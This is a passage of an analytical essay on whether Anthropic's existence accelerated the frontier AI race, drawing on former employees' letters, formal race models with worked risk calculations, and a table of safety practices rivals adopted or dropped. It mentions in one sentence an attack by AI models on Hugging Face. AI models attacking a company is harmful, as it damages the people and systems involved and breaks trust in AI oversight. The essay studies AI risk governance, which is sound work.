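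The company's published statements fit the employees' version better. *Core Views* promised care about demonstrating new capabilities and said that Anthropic did not wish to speed up progress, but it did not promise that Anthropic would never have the best model. Investors and recruits also relied on what people told them in private, however, and a former employee, Shaya Zarkesh, has since confirmed the general direction of the change. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes three stages. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, seven months after the release of Claude 3 Opus, so he did not witness the first change.

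He thinks Anthropic now puts competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Both companies are certainly under pressure. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for slower development, but that same week OpenAI told journalists that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Competition from Anthropic was one obvious reason for OpenAI to keep going, but so were competition from Google and Meta and the prospect of selling shares to the public.

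### Money, people and chips

A new company can add to the total effort that goes into AI, or it can take resources that its rivals would have used. Suppose that Anthropic uses an amount *R* of some resource, and that a share *d* of it would have gone to other frontier developers if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic then adds only

*R*(1 − *d*).

If nine-tenths of a safety-focused company's researchers would otherwise have been doing the same work at OpenAI or Google, the company has enlarged the field by a tenth of its own size. People who disagree about how much such a company adds to the field disagree about what share of its resources would have gone to other developers anyway. That share probably differs for money, people and chips.

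Anthropic's first money came largely from people who worried about AI risk, among them Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Critics say that these donors' trust made the company possible. One of the early investors has replied that the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but wanted sympathetic investors to reduce the influence of the profit motive. It is plausible that they could have raised the money elsewhere, since the team had just built GPT-3. If so, these investors probably made little difference to whether Anthropic existed, but that leaves open where the venture capitalists' money would have gone without the company.

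Later investments were much larger and came with a different pitch. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this had a reason to hurry, whichever company they backed. Nolan reported that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors who see success on that scale also learn that frontier AI can be profitable, and some of the money they then spend goes to Anthropic's rivals. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one, and investors could already have learned the same from OpenAI's success.

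Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman might be sending researchers to Anthropic. People who moved from OpenAI to do the same job did not add to the field's workforce. The worrying cases are people who would not have worked on capabilities anywhere else, and Zarkesh may be one. He writes that he joined in large part because he believed Anthropic's staff and leaders were altruistic. He worked on training AI to operate computers and later led a team building research infrastructure, both of which help make AI more capable.

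Defenders of such choices think the field gains more from conscientious staff than it loses by moving faster. If everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, people who fear it less will still do the work. This matters most when individual researchers can influence what their company does. Zarkesh and Coxon, who worked on the main stage of training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, each eventually decided they could do more good outside.

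Anthropic's chip purchases have little effect on the total supply at first, because factories can make only so many chips in a given year and most of those it buys would have gone to somebody else. Over several years, the effect grows as its orders help persuade manufacturers to build more factories.

### Lending respectability

People who worry about AI might have fought the scaling of language models harder if a company with no interest in safety had been doing it. Instead, the people in charge were their friends and colleagues, and critics say this left the safety community unsure whether to support them or stop them. Outsiders could also take comfort from the presence of so many safety researchers, and on this view Anthropic made building superintelligence seem like a responsible thing to do.

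Some insiders appear to have taken the worry seriously. One researcher declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans. Another person hesitated for the same reason but did invest, and has since said he cannot picture the world being obviously better if he had refused.

It is much harder to find anyone who accepted AI development because Anthropic made it respectable. By 2026 the company was at odds with much of its industry. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter, led by Huang, urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models. Google and OpenAI both signed. Anthropic's relations with software developers, policymakers and business partners were also strained.

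Anthropic's reputation for caution also exposes it to attack. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson argues that it is increasingly hard for a company to justify pursuing a technology that it says could kill a great many people. She could not have made that criticism of a developer that denied the danger. Anthropic may have reassured the public in its early years and alarmed it later. If so, the total effect on respectability would be nearly impossible to work out.

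### A moral reason to stay ahead

Most companies want to win because winning is profitable. Staff who believe their company is the most responsible have a second reason, because they think the world is safer when it leads. They then see a moral as well as a financial reason to avoid safety measures that slow the company down.

Coxon made this the centre of his criticism when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in posts quoted by The Tribune he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called entering the final stage of that race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought that anyone who tries to solve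 alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

He had little to gain by saying this. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that a better path exists, which depends on what governments and other companies would do.

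In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had failed to explain what people should do about the danger. Coxon gave no detailed plan, but he did make some proposals. He thought that recent accidents, such as the attack by AI models on the company Hugging Face, had made it more realistic for American developers to agree on a slower pace. He suggested that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers at the companies not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down.

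Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI's reasoning, partly confirmed his account of people's motives. Nolan reported that Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic had publicly given the second reason that June. It said that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone might be less safe if this let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson calls such reasoning circular and impossible to disprove. She asks why a sudden explosion of machine intelligence would be safer if it started at Anthropic.

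"Impossible to disprove" is too strong, since rivals could turn out to be careful, or Anthropic careless. But the people who would have to notice this have a motive to overlook it, and Zarkesh's letter is about that motive.

Zarkesh left Anthropic about three months before he published the letter, which is dated 26 November 2026 and which he updated on 1 December. He writes that he had "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and his doubts grew. He still believes that Anthropic began from a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. His argument is that these good intentions cause the problem:

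1. Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. If so, keeping it ahead is an altruistic thing to do.
3. Any safety measure that might put it behind therefore has to clear a very high bar.
4. Over time, the company gives up one safety principle after another to stay at the frontier.

Besides the change in strategy, Zarkesh gives two examples of the last step. In the first, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the second, Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models, and then reversed that decision. He attributes the reversal to competition. Stored records can help a company detect misuse, but many businesses want their data kept private, so there are reasons for either choice.

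Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that its safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

Yet none of these examples shows that the moral reason caused the harm. A company that cared only about money would also weaken a costly policy or give in to its biggest customers. The moral reason makes a difference if it persuades people who would have resisted a purely commercial argument. The best evidence that it does is Zarkesh's account of himself. He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he saw how far his reasoning served his wishes only after he left. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm.

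Anthropic's best answer is that it does sometimes accept the cost of falling behind, and Zarkesh agrees. He credits the company with:

- setting important precedents for safety and transparency;
- publishing valuable alignment research;
- working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of AI's risks;
- bringing outside evaluators into the company;
- delaying the next big training run for its frontier models;
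- moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

He describes the last three as meaningful sacrifices that Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals. They don't fit the view that the desire to lead always comes first. But they are recent, and most came after the public alarm of the summer and autumn, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would have done without that alarm.

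Zarkesh nevertheless finds the company's net effect on the world hard to justify. He says it has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, helping China through distillation, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. He doesn't estimate how large these effects are or weigh them against the benefits he lists. Like Coxon, he is better placed to report how his colleagues reasoned than to judge how fast AI would have advanced without them.

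### Distrust between rivals

Zarkesh worries more about a second consequence of the same belief. Anthropic justifies leading by saying it cannot trust others to lead. If it came to think better of OpenAI, it would lose part of its reason for pushing ahead. He believes this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman. For employees the incentive is personal, since "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions."

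Distrust matters more now than when the companies were only competing, because a joint slowdown requires them to agree on a measure of progress and believe that the others are respecting it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, which are the models before the later stages of training. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested the industry use this number to track and pace its progress.

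Such figures are among the best-kept secrets at AI companies, and OpenAI disclosed them without any assurance that others would too. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which relayed a Business Insider report on the letter, he was dismayed that Amodei's latest essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. He thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. If he is right, distrust also weakens the race to the top, which works only if rivals are willing to copy Anthropic.

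Zarkesh allows that OpenAI's proposal may be partly self-interested, since every way of pacing AI would favour some companies over others and OpenAI may expect this one to suit it. Perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, because a model's later training, its alignment and the filters around it also affect what harm it can do. Shared tests of dangerous abilities might be better in theory but very hard to run. Even with outside evaluators, some decisions would require judgement, and each company would have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the deal. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to every proposal and be unable to tell which objections come from self-interest.

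His remedy is mostly personal. He wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, as two people who happen to be in a position to shape the future, and he urges his former colleagues to meet people elsewhere in the industry. While at Anthropic, he had described its culture as a "hive mind" without seeing that its distrust was turning its most important potential partners into enemies. He understands why Anthropic distrusts OpenAI, which he used to find somewhat reckless himself, but he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Faisal (2026), citing Business Insider, reported in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

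Anthropic's distrust is easy to document. Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei was still saying he had seen no point in staying at OpenAI to argue with people he didn't trust. But he made that judgement in 2020, before he had a company whose existence depended on it. So the incentive Zarkesh describes can't have created the distrust, though it might sustain it.

The distrust may also be justified. Coxon, who worked at both companies, is no defender of Anthropic, but he found that OpenAI's staff took the danger less seriously than Anthropic's did. OpenAI has lobbied against mandatory outside audits while its leaders call for restraint. But Pachocki wants both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development, which supports Zarkesh's impression that Anthropic's competitors now share many of its fears.

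There is little direct evidence that distrust has prevented an agreement. One brief sentence in an essay is much weaker evidence than an example of Anthropic walking away from a workable deal would be. The rivals already cooperate on some things. Mowshowitz notes that in late November or early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand future code-breaking methods. But that didn't require any of them to give up a competitive advantage, and a slowdown would. Even if the companies trusted each other completely, they would still face Chinese competitors and an American government that wants to stay ahead.

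### Separating Anthropic's effect from the market's

Each of these routes operates alongside commercial pressure, which also speeds up the race and is usually stronger. OpenAI and Google were competing before Anthropic had a product. Investors want returns, employees own shares, and customers move to whichever model does their work best. When OpenAI starts training a stronger model, any of these could be the reason, and even its managers may not know which one was decisive.

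It is hard to tell whether Anthropic sped up the race by comparing the years before and after its founding, because ChatGPT, better chips and much more investment arrived in the same period. The most informative evidence is a record of what a rival's leaders said when they made a particular decision. The reports about ChatGPT's release are therefore better evidence than any graph of AI's progress, even though they rely on anonymous sources and concern only a few months.

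Suppose that either Anthropic or Google alone would have been enough to make OpenAI hurry in 2022. Removing only one of them would then have changed nothing, but removing both would have left OpenAI with no reason to hurry. If each rival is judged by what would have happened without it, each is harmless. A critic who looks at the whole group and a defender who looks at one company can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about responsibility.

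This difficulty is smaller when few others are doing the same work. In 2019 only one group was prepared to spend so heavily on scaling language models, so removing its leaders might have changed the timing a lot. By 2026 at least five American companies were at or near the frontier, and each could expect the others to continue if it left. So the case that these people sped up AI is strongest for their years at OpenAI, before they founded a safety-focused company.

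## When does adding a more careful competitor lower the total risk?

Anthropic could have sped up AI development and still made a catastrophe less likely. If it is much safer than its rivals and has a good chance of building advanced AI first, that benefit can outweigh the added risk from losing some time. Simple algebra is enough to calculate how much lost time it would outweigh.

### A break-even model

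As an illustration, suppose that somebody will build the first superintelligent system, and that each existing developer would have a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe with it. A more careful company, with a lower chance *c*, then enters the field and has a chance *s* of building the system first. If nothing else changed, its entry would cut the total risk by *s*(*r* − *c*).

But entry also brings the system forward by *d* years, and each lost year of preparation adds *k* percentage points of risk. Rivals may also copy some of the newcomer's safety practices, which removes *u* points. Entry lowers the total risk when

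*s*(*r* − *c*) + *u* > *kd*.

Suppose the risk is 30% if one of the other developers is first and 20% if the newcomer is, and the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first. Suppose also that each year by which its entry speeds up the race adds 5 percentage points, and that the others copy none of its safety practices. Before counting any speed-up, its entry lowers the total risk by 3.3 points, so a speed-up of more than eight months would outweigh the benefit. If copying lowers the risk by another 2 points, the limit rises to about 13 months. Rumours about Claude may have hurried OpenAI by a few months, which would be within both limits.

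Each row below changes one number in the first example and gives the longest speed-up that entry could cause without raising the total risk:

| Number changed | Unfavourable value | Limit | Favourable value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's chance of being first (*s*) | 1 in 6 | 4 months | 1 in 2 | 12 months |
| Newcomer's safety advantage (*r* − *c*) | 2 points | 7 weeks | 20 points | 16 months |
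| Effect of copying (*u*) | 0 points | 8 months | 5 points | 20 months |
| Cost of a lost year (*k*) | 28 points | 6 weeks | 1 point | 40 months |

Builders and critics disagree most about *k*, the harm done by losing a year. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, which implies a *k* near zero for that period. Builders and critics disagree less about *r* and *c*, since many of Anthropic's critics grant that it takes more care than its rivals. Mowshowitz, however, thinks its safeguards would fail against superintelligence anyway, which would make *r* and *c* nearly equal.

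The high value in the table comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models the last stage of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that companies racing through this stage in 18 months run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Taking a year longer cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, to 47%. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, an extra year cuts it by roughly 15 points.

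Amodei and Gan could both be right, because they are talking about different years. A company that makes the final stage start a year earlier takes away a year of early preparation, which may be worth little, but one that shortens the final stage by a year does far more damage. So Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic is pushing its rivals towards recursive self-improvement could be more serious than any complaint about 2022.

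### *Racing to the Precipice*

The break-even model assumes that the other developers stay as careful as they were before. But a new rival may make them cut corners, which raises *r*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of how this happens.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on precautions when µ is small.

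A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1), with µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither team can improve by changing its own:

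1. The teams are in the same position, so both choose the same safety level, *p*, and each wins half the time.
2. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. A win is worth *p*, so the team gains *p* points.
3. The cut also makes its AI one point more likely to fail in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs it half a point.
4. The gain and the cost balance when *p* is one half.

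Each team therefore accepts a 50% risk of disaster. With *n* teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team in this race knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk is 67%. If both teams know everything, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. The lead averages one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

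Their formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full hostility, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams and a larger role for skill both make the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

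### Adding a careful team to the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, all the teams want the same things. A third team therefore only adds competition, which raises the risk from 50% to 67% in the no-information case. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a newcomer that cares more about safety, but their equations can describe one.

Suppose the third team commits to a 25% risk, half of what the other two were accepting, whatever they do. Its precautions lower its score, so it wins only 11% of the time. The other two now face more competition and cut their safety from 50% to 44%. The total risk rises slightly, to 52%. If the third team insists on complete safety, it wins less than 4% of the time and the total risk stays at about 50%.

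Giving the careful team more talent doesn't solve the problem. If it could win 40% of the time at a 25% risk, it would lower the total risk by 10 points according to the break-even formula. But its rivals would respond by cutting their safety to 32%, and the total risk would still be about 51%. The careful team would have to be capable enough to win 60% of the time to bring the risk down to 44%.

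These results exaggerate how real companies would respond, because they assume maximum hostility. Few people at OpenAI or Google can think that Anthropic succeeding would be as bad as a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out copying. But it shows that the terms in the break-even formula affect one another, because a company's precautions can reduce its chance of being first and its presence can make its rivals more dangerous.

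### Can one company's caution slow the others?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains a more hopeful result for the careful company. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by another firm would harm them anyway.

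In the model, caution can also spread. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

This is the best formal support for Anthropic's strategy, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause. A public project also differs from a company whose investors expect a return. And founding a new company adds a competitor to the race, unlike a commitment by a firm already in it.

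In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership, but the lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is a large reduction, but only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The risk is also slightly higher than the 53% it would be if only the other two labs existed.

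That comparison depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs share it. All the labs also spend the same 5% of their computing power on safety, so the restrained lab is slower than the others but not otherwise safer. When one lab slows a little, the others also slow if the prize for leadership is large compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway, but they speed up if it is small.

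### When every company thinks it is the safest

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drops the assumption that developers consider each other equally safe. Two players decide when to launch an AGI, and the first to launch gets nearly all the benefit. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. If the players think they are equally likely to succeed, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on who wants to launch first, because a player who waits is just as exposed to it.

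The catastrophe matters again when a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Let *D* be the cost of a catastrophe, *I* the cost of launching, and *p* and *q* the player's estimates of the chance that its own system and its rival's would be safe. It prefers to launch first once AGI is worth more than

[*I* − *D*(*p* − *q*)] / *p*.

Tan calls *D*(*p* − *q*) the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so a company that trusts its own system more than its rival's is more eager to launch first the more it fears AI. Suppose that launching costs 20, the player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe. If it thinks its rival's system is equally safe, it prefers to launch first once AGI is worth 25. If it gives its rival's system only a 70% chance, the threshold falls to 12.5. If it would also lose 200 in a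 catastrophe rather than 100, the threshold falls to zero, and the player would launch even a nearly worthless system rather than let its rival go first.

This is a more precise version of what Coxon and Zarkesh said about the moral reason to stay ahead. But the conclusion depends on the rival being ready to launch. A player that could persuade its rival to wait would have no such reason to hurry. If the player is right that it is safer, launching first does reduce the risk. The problem arises when both players believe they are the safer one, since at most one can be right and each leaves the other less time for safety work.

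Tan cites Amodei as an example, quoting his phrase "maximize leverage" as a reason for racing to the frontier, but Amodei meant it as a reason to focus on risks. Anthropic's "calculated bet" would have been a better example.

### Leaders and laggards

When a careful company takes the lead, someone else falls behind, which can be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines this danger by modeling two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is close to the leader, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to win. In that case, letting it catch up lowers the shared risk.

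Companies resemble states only loosely, but in 2026 Anthropic's rivals were close behind and very capable. If they were also hostile enough, Anthropic's lead would have made them more reckless. This would add to any risk Anthropic created by entering the field, and Anthropic could reduce the added risk by staying level with the others.

The same tendency appeared in a laboratory game with human players. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development without knowing how long the race would last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their early choices and their opponents' behaviour also affected their later choices, so a taste for risk alone could not explain the results. Players in a short game have no safety staff or regulators to answer to, so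 the effect could be much larger or smaller in a company.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that when competitors are holding back the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions safer can lead them to go ahead. Some or all of the benefit of copied safety practices then disappears, much as Binder found for superintelligence. In the break-even formula, *u* could even be negative.

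### Trust and transparency

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information comes from a model of a race in which each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but they pace themselves without any government forcing them to if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself.

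In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. AI companies watch and respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to disclosures such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, at least when the companies are trying to agree on a slower pace.

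Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei said he would prefer that too but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and model their problem. In their model, each firm would rather stop if the other does, but the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust they may either race or stop at once, and with high trust two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

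This gives Zarkesh's complaint about distrust more weight than the break-even formula suggests. A company can be safer than its competitors and still raise the total risk if its founding, or the way it talks about its rivals, makes everyone less willing to believe that the others would stop.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that waiting makes AI safer, and few allow for what developers learn by releasing it. Millions of users find faults that laboratory tests miss, so researchers may learn less in a year without products than in a year with them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include this kind of learning in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, so that too few enter. An early entrant that publishes what goes wrong could then help the others. They also find that competition can lead firms to release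 AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, as those of the leading AI companies are.

The models also leave out a company's influence on the law. Gan compares racing with a rule that binds every lab but doesn't ask how such a rule might come about. In that model, the best common rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. If a careful company made such a rule even five percentage points more likely, that alone would lower the risk by about 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain in the first break-even example. If its reassuring presence made the rule five points less likely, the risk would rise by the same amount. A modest political effect in either direction could therefore matter more than the company's own safety record.

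Nor do the models let a company change what its rivals believe about the danger itself, although much of Anthropic's research and public warning aims to do that. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum, shows why this could be important. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the cost of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is below

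*W* / (*W* + *D*),

each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Above it, each prefers to pause as long as the other pauses too. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. Persuading a rival that the risk is 15% instead of 5% could therefore turn it from an opponent of any pause into a willing partner, though both sides would still need to check that the other had stopped.

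Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a similar point without equations in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, when they expect large shared gains from responsible development and large shared losses from irresponsible development, and when neither side can gain or lose much if one breaks the agreement. They recommended correcting rivals who ignore safety risks or overestimate how much their interests conflict. A frontier company may be well placed to do this, but a university or a government institute may be too, and neither would add a competitor.

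### One critic's score

Some people guess at the total without using a model. In an online discussion, one critic scored an average AI company at −100 for each dollar it spends and Anthropic at −75. The critic thought a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone, but that the company made things worse overall by adding to the competition. The critic also saw a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that Anthropic was the most harmful company, because its partial concern for safety might create false confidence and prevent good regulation.

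A negative score per dollar doesn't settle whether the world would be better without Anthropic, which also draws money away from its rivals. Suppose that a share *f* of its money would otherwise have gone to average AI companies and the rest to harmless uses. Each dollar that Anthropic spends then changes the total by

100*f* − 75.

By the critic's own numbers, Anthropic reduces harm if more than three-quarters of its money would have gone to average AI companies anyway, and increases it otherwise. The calculation treats harm as proportional to spending, so it leaves out any extra harm from having one more company in the race.

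## Have other companies copied the safety practices?

If rivals copy a careful company's precautions, the company can lower the risk even from models it doesn't build. Amodei says rivals become interested in a practice once recruits mention it, but they can be interested without adopting it. The record since 2023 shows which practices they adopted, and which they kept once doing so became burdensome.

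| Practice | First | Followers | Did the first cause the rest? | Under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; about a dozen companies by early 2025 | Probably in part, but governments also asked for frameworks | Companies kept the frameworks but loosened the terms |
| Promise to stop if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; 16 companies at Seoul, May 2024 | Probably in part | Four leading companies weakened or dropped it |
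| Detailed safety report on each major model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic was a follower here | Some reports came late or never in 2025; California now requires them |
| Strong filters against biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Little evidence; OpenAI was already preparing its own | In use, though Amodei says rivals advertise looser ones |
| Regular company-wide Risk Reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | None at the frontier by early 2026 | No copying yet | Too new to tell |
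| Refusing some military uses | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI made its own deal within hours | No | Anthropic lost Pentagon business |
| Refusing customers controlled from China | Anthropic, 2025 | None that Amodei knows of | No | Still in force |

### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's RSP was the first from a frontier company. It defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs, and matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. Williams and Freund recount that this first version included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

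OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. The framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including hacking and weapons, and OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which listed "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm.

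Days later, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks of their own by February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance.

The order of events and the similarities between the documents suggest that Anthropic influenced the other companies. Even Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the RSP's later changes, credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks. But others were also calling for such policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had helped to develop the idea and urged every developer to adopt it. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. By the time of the summit,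 OpenAI had announced that it was writing its own policy, only about five weeks after Anthropic published one.

Safety frameworks seem to have spread mainly through governments and nonprofits, and less through the competition for recruits that Amodei describes. Anthropic showed that a company could publish one and still grow quickly, which made it harder for others to refuse. Frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with vaguer promises.

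Anthropic followed others in publishing model reports. Researchers, mostly at Google, had proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published a much fuller "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic later raised the standard, and its May 2025 report on Claude 4 ran to about 120 pages. Other companies were becoming less thorough that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card for it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Such a report costs almost nothing compared with training a model, but waiting for it can delay a launch.

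### From voluntary frameworks to SB 53

California turned both practices into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

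The law is the best evidence that a voluntary practice can outlast competition. A company can no longer save time by skipping the report, and its rivals face the same rule. But the law lets each company decide what its framework requires, and it sets no level of danger at which anyone has to stop.

SB 53 set a legal minimum for safety practices. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that the company argued for a stronger version. Anthropic's record on SB 1047, an earlier bill from 2024, is more mixed. That bill would have let the state act against careless developers before a catastrophe happened. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow that power, which helped make the bill weaker than its sponsors wanted. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but Newsom vetoed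 the bill.

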